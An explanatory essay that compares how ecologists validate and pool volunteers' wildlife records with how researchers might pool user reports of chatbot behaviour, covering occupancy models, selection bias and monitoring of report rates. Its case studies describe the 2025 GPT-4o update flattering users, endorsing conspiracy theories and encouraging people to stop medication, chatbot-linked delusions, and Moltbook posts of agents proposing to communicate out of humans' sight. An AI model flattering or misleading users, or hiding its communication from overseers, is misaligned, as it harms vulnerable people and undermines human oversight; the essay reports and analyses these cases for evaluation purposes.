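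Bristow's defenders also argue that he would have needed a steady supply of fresh foreign birds for decades, before modern freezers existed. Of the rejected records, 118 date from the First World War, when German submarines were attacking shipping. The defenders say records dropped after 1916 because many of the men who supplied him had joined the army.

Nicholson himself later accepted that up to about 250 of the records might be genuine. BTO's *The Hastings Rarities Affair* notes that most of the species have since returned to the British list because of new records, and that nobody may ever know how many of the old records were fraudulent or who was responsible. The new records show that these species can reach Britain, but not that Bristow's specimens arrived there alive.

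Fraud is still the best explanation for much of the pattern. The experts had checked the species but could not check where each bird had died. The records lacked proof of provenance, in particular a named witness who had seen the bird in the field and whom an editor could question.

### The stones that scholars refused to believe in

An editor who strikes out 595 records to remove perhaps 350 bad ones also loses many good ones. The history of meteorites shows how much harm this kind of strictness can do.

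For centuries, people reported stones falling from the sky. In 1768, farm workers near Lucé, in France, heard a loud noise, saw a stone come down and found it too hot to touch. The Academy of Sciences in Paris asked three chemists, including Antoine Lavoisier, to examine it. They decided it was an ordinary stone that lightning had struck. After another fall in southwest France in 1790, about 300 people supported a statement describing what they saw. The physicist Pierre Bertholon lamented that a whole town had certified a folk tale.

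The scholars had reason to doubt reports of stones falling from the sky. Some of the "thunderstones" that villagers treasured were really fossils or prehistoric axes, and no accepted theory allowed for rocks in space. Any single report was therefore more likely to be a mistake than evidence that astronomers were wrong.

In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni compared reports from different countries and centuries. Witnesses who could not have copied one another described the same sequence of a fireball, an explosion and falling stones. He concluded that the stones came from space. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard found nickel, which is uncommon in ordinary rocks, in stones that had reportedly fallen in England, Italy, India and Bohemia.

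On April 26, 1803, about 3,000 stones fell around the town of L'Aigle in Normandy. The French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who went from village to village questioning people. Their accounts agreed, and the stones lay within an ellipse about ten kilometers long. The stones looked alike and did not match the local rock, and nobody had noticed any there before that day. After Biot's report, most scholars accepted that stones fall from the sky.

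In 1768, the Academy's chemists had a voucher specimen, the Lucé stone, and several witnesses. They could reasonably have declined to accept the report, but instead they explained it away. An "unconfirmed" category like eBird's would have kept the stone available for comparison with the next one, without requiring anyone to accept the report yet.

### ChatGPT's winter break

In late 2023 many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, writing half of a program and telling them to finish the rest. On December 7 OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said that it had not updated the model since November 11. Some users then suggested, half joking, that ChatGPT was slowing down for the holidays. The idea had some basis, because ChatGPT's hidden instructions included the date and the model had learned from text by people who do less work in December.

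Rob Lynch, a developer, used the API to test whether GPT-4 Turbo gave shorter answers when the date was in December. He gave it the same programming task 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December date. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, tried to reproduce the result and found no statistically significant difference.

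A small repeat that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none. Judging from Lynch's figures, a repeat with 80 answers for each month would miss a real difference of the size he found more than four times in ten. But Lynch's own result is weak too, because he used one task and two dates, and almost any change to a prompt may alter answer length a little. A proper test would have used many tasks and all twelve months, to see whether December stood out from the normal variation between months. Even if the difference is real, answers that are 5% shorter can't explain why ChatGPT left programs half finished.

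In January 2024 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo meant to reduce this laziness. The users had therefore noticed a real problem, but the seasonal explanation remained a guess.

The case most resembles the canals of Mars, where observers joined real marks on the disc into a pattern that meant something to them. Publicity probably contributed too, as it did in Rotterdam, because anyone who had heard the theory would remember an unhelpful answer in December. Lynch could test the idea within days on an ordinary computer, while astronomers had to wait decades for better telescopes and a spacecraft to settle the question of the canals. But OpenAI soon replaced the model, so nobody could check whether the same one slowed down again the following December, whereas Mars stayed the same while astronomers argued about it.

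### The agents of Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network for AI agents (programs that use a language model to act for their owners). People were only supposed to watch. Within days, screenshots spread of agents founding a religion and proposing to talk where humans couldn't read along. Well-known AI researchers shared some of them with amazement.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, looked into three of the most popular screenshots of Moltbook posts about private communication. He traced two to accounts whose human owners were marketing messaging apps for AI, and could not find the third post on the site. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents. Moltbook could not check whether an account belonged to an AI, so a person could post directly while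 posing as one.

The Moltbook posts most closely match the Hastings Rarities. The posts existed, as the birds did, but again nobody had established where they came from. Some of the people behind them had something to sell, and prominent experts helped spread the news. Moltbook's false posts came to light much faster, though, because Stewart could look up the accounts from his desk, while nobody in 1962 could find most of the men who had supposedly shot the birds.

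The two cases also differ in what "genuine" means. A bird either was or wasn't alive when it reached Sussex, but a Moltbook post can be partly the agent's work and partly its owner's. The owner might have written every word, suggested a topic, or only given the agent a gloomy personality weeks earlier. Even an agent that nobody was directing had read posts from other agents' accounts, some of them written by people. To tell these cases apart, a reader would need the agent's full log, including its standing instructions and whatever it read just before posting.

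## Pooling reports: what can be estimated and what cannot

Even after a project has checked each report, three problems remain when it combines them. Some observers miss behavior that occurred, some record behavior that didn't, and the conversations aren't a random sample. Ecologists have good statistical methods for the first two problems. The third is much harder to correct, and it limits what pooled chatbot reports can show.

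### Telling "absent" from "missed"

A surveyor who visits a pond once and hears no frogs can't tell whether the pond has none or the frogs were quiet. An occupancy model uses repeated visits to separate the two. It has two unknowns: ψ (psi), the share of sites where the species lives, and p, the chance of recording it on one visit to a site where it lives. With three visits, the probability of hearing frogs only on the second is

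ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

and the probability of never hearing them is

ψ × (1 − p)^3 + (1 − ψ)

The first term of the second formula covers ponds where the surveyor missed the frogs, and the last term covers ponds without frogs. The analyst looks for the values of ψ and p that best fit the records. Here is an invented survey of 100 ponds.

| Visits with frogs, out of three | Ponds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
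| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 |

The surveyors heard frogs at 35 ponds, including 15 where they heard them on one visit and 15 where they heard them on two. In this model, the number of ponds with two detections divided by the number with one should equal p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of hearing frogs on a single visit to an occupied pond. The two numbers are equal, so p is 50%. In three visits, the surveyors would then miss the frogs at one occupied pond in eight. The 35 ponds are therefore seven eighths of the occupied ponds, which puts the total at about 40.

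For chatbots, a site is a prompt setting, which combines one model version, one set of instructions and one opening prompt. Each conversation in that setting is a visit, and it counts as a detection if the observer records the behavior. ψ is the share of settings in which the behavior can occur, and p is the share of conversations in those settings in which observers record it.

Detecting a rare chatbot behavior requires many more conversations than a frog survey requires visits. If the chance of detecting the behavior in one conversation, p, is 2%, three conversations per setting would miss it in 94% of the settings where it can occur. With so few detections, the statistical model can hardly distinguish a behavior that is rare everywhere from one that is common in a few settings.

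The model also assumes that a site doesn't change between visits, so conversations from before and after a chatbot update have to count as different sites.

In this arrangement, p combines how often the chatbot shows a behavior with how often the observer notices it. A project can separate the two by treating each saved conversation as a site and each reader as a visit, something birders can do only with recordings. If three people independently mark the same transcripts, ψ becomes the share of conversations that contain the behavior, and p becomes the share of those conversations in which one reader catches it.

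The basic model assumes that nobody records frogs that aren't there, but an extended version allows for false positives. It uses p₁₁ for the chance of a record where the species lives and p₁₀ for the chance of a false record where it doesn't. The probability of a particular sequence of n visits with y records is

ψ × p₁₁^y × (1 − p₁₁)^(n − y) + (1 − ψ) × p₁₀^y × (1 − p₁₀)^(n − y)

The extension matters a lot when each site gets many visits. Suppose observers hold 50 conversations in each of 200 prompt settings. The behavior can occur in 40 of the settings, and observers record it in 10% of conversations there. In the other 160, they record it by mistake in 1% of conversations. About 63 of those 160 settings would have at least one false record. Added to the 40 real ones, they would make it seem that the behavior can occur in about half of all settings, when the true share is a fifth.

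The extended model can largely separate the real settings from the others, because the real ones average five records each and the others average half a record. But the formula gives the same result if the analyst swaps the two groups, so the records alone don't show which group is real. The analyst has to assume that true records are more frequent than false ones, or confirm some records from the transcripts.

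### How well pooled bird lists match a structured survey

In some countries, ornithologists can test their corrections against a structured survey that covers the same birds as the volunteers' own lists. Robinson, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Same view through a different lens*, compared trends from eBird and the North American Breeding Bird Survey between 2012 and 2022 for 5,577 combinations of species and region. The two sources showed clear trends in opposite directions in only 1.3% of cases, and the median difference between them was close to zero.

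The 1.3% makes the agreement look a little better than it is. For 81% of the combinations, the survey's estimate was too uncertain to tell an increase from a decline, so eBird could not clearly contradict it. In the remaining thousand or so, eBird clearly showed the opposite trend about 7% of the time. That is still good agreement for data from observers who choose where to go.

Having many checklists helps when estimating bird population trends from volunteers' reports. The Wildlife Society's *Does citizen science work as well as federal bird monitoring* describes an earlier comparison of 574 species by a graduate student named Horns. For species with at least 10,000 eBird checklists, the trend differed from the federal survey's by 0.4% a year, which would add up to about 8% over 20 years.

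Results from Britain were less encouraging. In *Robustness of simple avian population trend models for semi-structured citizen science data*, Boersch-Supan, Trask and Baillie (2019) used complete lists from BirdTrack, a British project similar to eBird. Yearly changes in how often birders reported a species correlated positively with the results of a structured survey for 90 of 141 species (64%). They concluded that their simple method was reliable only for common and widespread species.

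The lists also tended to understate change. On average, the trend from the lists was

reported change = −16% + 0.64 × change in the survey

A species whose numbers stayed the same from 2005 to 2017 would therefore seem to have fallen by 16%, and one that grew by 25% would seem stable. Individual species varied widely around this pattern. The method accounted for the length of the outing, the date and the number of species on the list, but not for where people chose to go.

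The structured survey found 29 of the species at more than 45% of its sites. The share of sites these birds occupied barely moved even when their numbers changed, because most suitable sites already had some. For the same reason, a chatbot project should count the conversations with complaints rather than record only whether a week's conversations included any. For someone who has 200 conversations a week, a rise in the complaint rate from 2% to 4% would increase the chance of at least one complaint only from 98% to nearly 100%.

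Adding volunteers' lists to a good survey may improve only some estimates. *Joint analysis of structured and semi-structured community science data improves precision* found that combining eBird with the Breeding Bird Survey made estimates of how common birds were more precise, but not estimates of their trends.

### Why 20,000 conversations can be worth 25

Chatbots have no structured survey to show how far off the volunteers are. But a formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows how large the error would be for a given amount of selection bias:

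error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average among the reported cases minus the average among all cases. Here f is the fraction of cases that people reported, and σ is the standard deviation of the behavior, which measures how much it varies from case to case. For a behavior that occurs in a share m of conversations, σ is √(m × (1 − m)). The correlation between being reported and showing the behavior, ρ (rho), is zero if people report conversations without regard to the behavior and positive if they favor conversations that include it.

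The formula is exact because it follows from the definition of a correlation. The error equals the covariance between reporting and behavior divided by f, and that covariance is ρ × σ × √(f × (1 − f)).

Recall model A, which complains in 2% of its 2,000,000 conversations. Suppose that users donate 20,000 of these to a research project, so f is 1%, and that ρ is only 0.02. Then

error = 0.02 × √(0.99/0.01) × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.02 × 9.95 × 0.14 = 0.028

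The donated conversations would show a complaint rate of about 4.8%, more than twice the true rate. An analyst who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is far too small to cover the true rate.

In this example, a correlation of only 0.02 means that users donated 2.4% of the conversations with a complaint and 1.0% of those without one. Enthusiasts' preferences are probably much stronger than that.

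The same reasoning shows how many randomly chosen conversations would have a typical error of this size:

n = f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01 ÷ (0.99 × 0.0004) ≈ 25

A sample of 25 conversations is too small to give a reliable complaint rate, since most such samples would contain no complaints. The 20,000 donated conversations are no better for estimating that rate, although they would be far more useful for studying a wide variety of complaints.

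Collecting more donations may not reduce the error. Under the formula, the error shrinks as f grows only if ρ stays the same. If users remain two and a half times as likely to donate a conversation with a complaint as one without, ρ rises along with f. The estimate would then be 4.8% whether they donated 20,000 conversations or 200,000.

No one can calculate ρ from the donated conversations alone, because it also depends on the conversations people did not donate. If the company let outsiders read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, their estimate of how common the behavior is would typically be off by less than half a percentage point.

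### What ecologists learned from heather

Boyd, Stewart and Pescott (2024), in *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, applied Meng's reasoning to volunteers' records of heather in Britain. They divided the country into squares one kilometer wide and asked what share had heather. Satellite maps, supplemented by botanists' records, gave them a good approximation of the true share.

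Volunteers recorded plants in 43% of the squares between 1987 and 1999, and in 62% between 2010 and 2019. Both samples were very large, but the volunteers under-sampled squares with heather. The correlation between a square being sampled and containing heather was −0.115 in the first period and −0.057 in the second. By the formula above, the roughly 99,000 squares sampled in the first period were as informative as about 57 chosen at random.

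The change over time was even harder to estimate. Heather disappeared from a net 4.7% of all squares, but the volunteers' records underestimated the number of squares with heather more in the first period than in the second. This created a false increase that hid much of the decline.

Boyd and colleagues then tried six ways of adjusting the records, using each square's elevation and the proportion of it that was protected. Every method moved the estimated trend towards the true value, but the estimates were still far off, and none of the 95% intervals included the true value. The choice of method mattered less than the choice of variables. An earlier version of the study used more variables, and most of its adjusted estimates for the second period were worse than the unadjusted ones.

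An adjustment works by giving more weight to the kinds of places, or conversations, that volunteers neglect. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's conversations are about personal matters and 11% of those contain a complaint, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 2%. If 40% of the donated conversations are about personal matters, the donations will show a rate of 5%. An analyst who knows the true share of personal conversations can reweight the two groups:

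0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

Reweighting by topic removes the whole error only if donors don't favor complaints within each topic. If they are twice as likely to donate a conversation with a complaint as one without, whatever the topic, the reweighted estimate is about 3.8%.

*Treating gaps and biases in biodiversity data as a missing data problem* likewise explains that species data are biased when the factors that influence where people look also influence where the species occurs. For chatbots, the behavior itself is often the reason someone reports a conversation. Information about topics or users cannot fully correct for the resulting bias.

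### Reporting systems that watch for a rise

Doctors and regulators have long used one-sided reports without trying to turn them into rates. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI. People report specific experiences with one AI system, an organization combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and certain patterns in the combined reports lead to action.

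The organization might be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A developer can fix the problem but may prefer to ignore it. An outside body can apply pressure, but it has little information beyond the reports.

Their main model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. A single report proves little, because some people would have fallen ill anyway. Officials compare how often each kind of problem is reported with a baseline and investigate any unusual rise.

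After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors published individual cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers later analyzed the pooled reports and found that the raised risk was mostly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking down the reports by age and sex from the start could have revealed this sooner.

A chatbot project could use a baseline in the same way. Suppose it normally receives 20 reports a week of a chatbot encouraging a delusion. If reports arrive independently, 35 or more in a week would occur by chance about once in 650 weeks, so a week like that would justify an investigation. But a project that tracked ten behaviors would make 520 weekly comparisons a year and could expect a false alarm roughly every 15 months.

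News coverage can also increase the number of reports, as it did with the red panda. The project could check whether other reports about the same chatbot rose too. If reports that it encouraged delusions double while complaints about slow answers stay level, greater general attention to the chatbot does not explain the increase. A news story about delusions still could, so the investigators would need to read the transcripts and rerun some of the prompts.

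Collecting complaints isn't enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns by analyzing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted. FLARE-AI, the form for reporting AI flaws, likewise supplies individual reports that someone else would have to combine.

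*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) is an early test of the idea in a hospital system. It examines comments from clinicians who use an AI program to write their medical notes, to see whether the comments reveal risks to patients. This is a favorable case because the clinicians are trained to recognize the program's mistakes and the hospital can change how they use it.

Acting on reports can affect which reports arrive later. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a supervisor with more AI risk reports than it could handle. When the supervisor took the highest-priority reports first, it dealt with more of the severe risks, which were reported mainly by experts. But it could neglect problems reported by ordinary users, who then had less reason to report. The size of this effect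 depends on the simulation's assumptions, but a project that investigated only dramatic reports would probably receive fewer reports of dull behavior, and its baseline rate for that behavior would drift downward.

### The flattering update and the delusions

In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of extreme sycophancy, such as the chatbot endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by April 29.

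No formal reporting system was involved, but Dai and colleagues suggest that Twitter partly served as one, because likes and reposts showed that many people had the same complaint. The behavior was also unusually easy to share because it affected all sorts of users, anyone could produce an example in a minute, and the examples were often funny or alarming. A fault that affected only a few users, or took weeks to develop, would have been much less likely to spread this way.

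Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions" during long involvement with ChatGPT. Rolling Stone reported on these accounts in May 2025, and The New York Times described similar cases in June. Some of the crises had begun weeks before the April update, so withdrawing the update could not have solved the problem.

OpenAI responded more slowly. In August 2025, about three months after the Rolling Stone article, it published a post about how ChatGPT should treat users' personal and emotional struggles. Dai and colleagues knew of no post that explicitly addressed the delusions.

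They give two likely reasons. The first is that the delusions were a more complicated problem, with no single update to reverse. The second is that Reddit threads and magazine articles present individual stories, which are less persuasive evidence of a pattern than thousands of matching complaints. A third difficulty is that some people develop delusions without using a chatbot, just as some unvaccinated people get myocarditis, so a collection of cases can't show how many of them ChatGPT caused. With the flattery, by contrast, users could compare the chatbot's answers with those from the week before.

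### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pooled posts can reveal slow changes as well as sudden ones. The study used software to sort 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, dating from December 2022 to November 2025, into topics and tracked each topic's share of the total. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support grew from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment to the chatbot rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025.

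Both trends turned upward at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The exact date is uncertain because the statistical model allowed trends to change direction only on the dates of twelve major releases. This excluded, for example, the introduction of ChatGPT's memory feature a month earlier. A few very active users did not cause the rise, since about half of each day's posts came from people posting there for the first time.

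The researchers also tested whether someone following the forum at the time could have noticed. Their monitoring method raises an alert when a topic's share is clearly more than 5% above its past level. For therapy, the earliest alert would have come on October 29, 2024, about six months before the sycophancy episode. OpenAI had already mentioned possible emotional attachment in a safety report on GPT-4o that August, so the alert would have added evidence that emotional use was growing.

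This test benefited from hindsight, because the researchers chose therapy knowing that it had grown. The result also depended on how the software defined the topic. A version that had learned its topics from the first 16 weeks of posts never raised an alert.

The posts are a poor guide to how common emotional use was. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of complaints about the new model involved emotional support or attachment, but a study by OpenAI's economics team classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about companionship or social and emotional issues. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to show that people's feelings strongly influence what they post.

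People can also post less about an activity while continuing to do it. The share of posts about programming fell over the three years, probably because programming with ChatGPT was no longer new or because programmers had moved to more specialized forums. Someone who treated posts as a measure of use would have concluded that programmers were giving up on ChatGPT.

### Four claims and the data each one needs

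A pool of reports that is useless for one claim may be quite good enough for another.

| Claim | Data needed |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can behave this way | One well-documented case that other people can reproduce or examine |
| The behavior changed on a certain date | Reports collected in the same way before and after the date |
| The behavior is more common in one model than in another | Comparable conversations with both models, including the uneventful ones |
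| The behavior occurs at a certain rate | A random sample of the conversations that the rate is meant to describe |

Selection bias does not weaken a claim that a behavior exists if the transcript showing it is genuine and complete. Once a few people have reproduced the behavior, more reports add little evidence that it exists.

Reports can show when a chatbot's behavior changed even if they are heavily biased, provided the bias stays constant. If users post 1% of the complaints they see, both before and after an update, then doubling the complaint rate will double the posts per conversation. A sudden jump is better evidence than a slow drift, because thousands of users are unlikely to change their posting habits overnight unless a news story prompts them to. The mix of reports must also stay the same. *ROBITT*, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of ecological trends, warns that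 if people survey some areas more heavily in certain years, a difference between places can look like a change over time. A chatbot project would have this problem if a group of users who discuss consciousness joined halfway through the year.

Comparing two models is harder because both must be tested with the same prompts and settings and, where possible, by the same observers. If the true rates are 2% and 4%, the project needs about 1,100 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of finding a clear difference. The result would apply only to those prompts, since the model that complains more about summarizing reports might complain less about writing poems.

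Claims about frequency require the strongest evidence, and forum posts can't support them. The conversations have to come from a random sample, and the project has to correct for readers' mistakes, because false positives can outnumber real cases when a behavior is rare. The project also has to say whether it is counting conversations or people. If 2% of a chatbot's conversations contain a complaint, 64% of people could see at least one in 50 conversations, which sounds far more alarming.

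Anthropic's Clio system groups Claude conversations by subject to show how people use the model, but outsiders can't check the underlying conversations. An independent project could invite a random sample of users to share every conversation from a set week, with private details removed. Many would refuse, and those who agreed might use chatbots differently from those who didn't. But the project would know how many people it had asked, and participants could not share only their strangest conversations.
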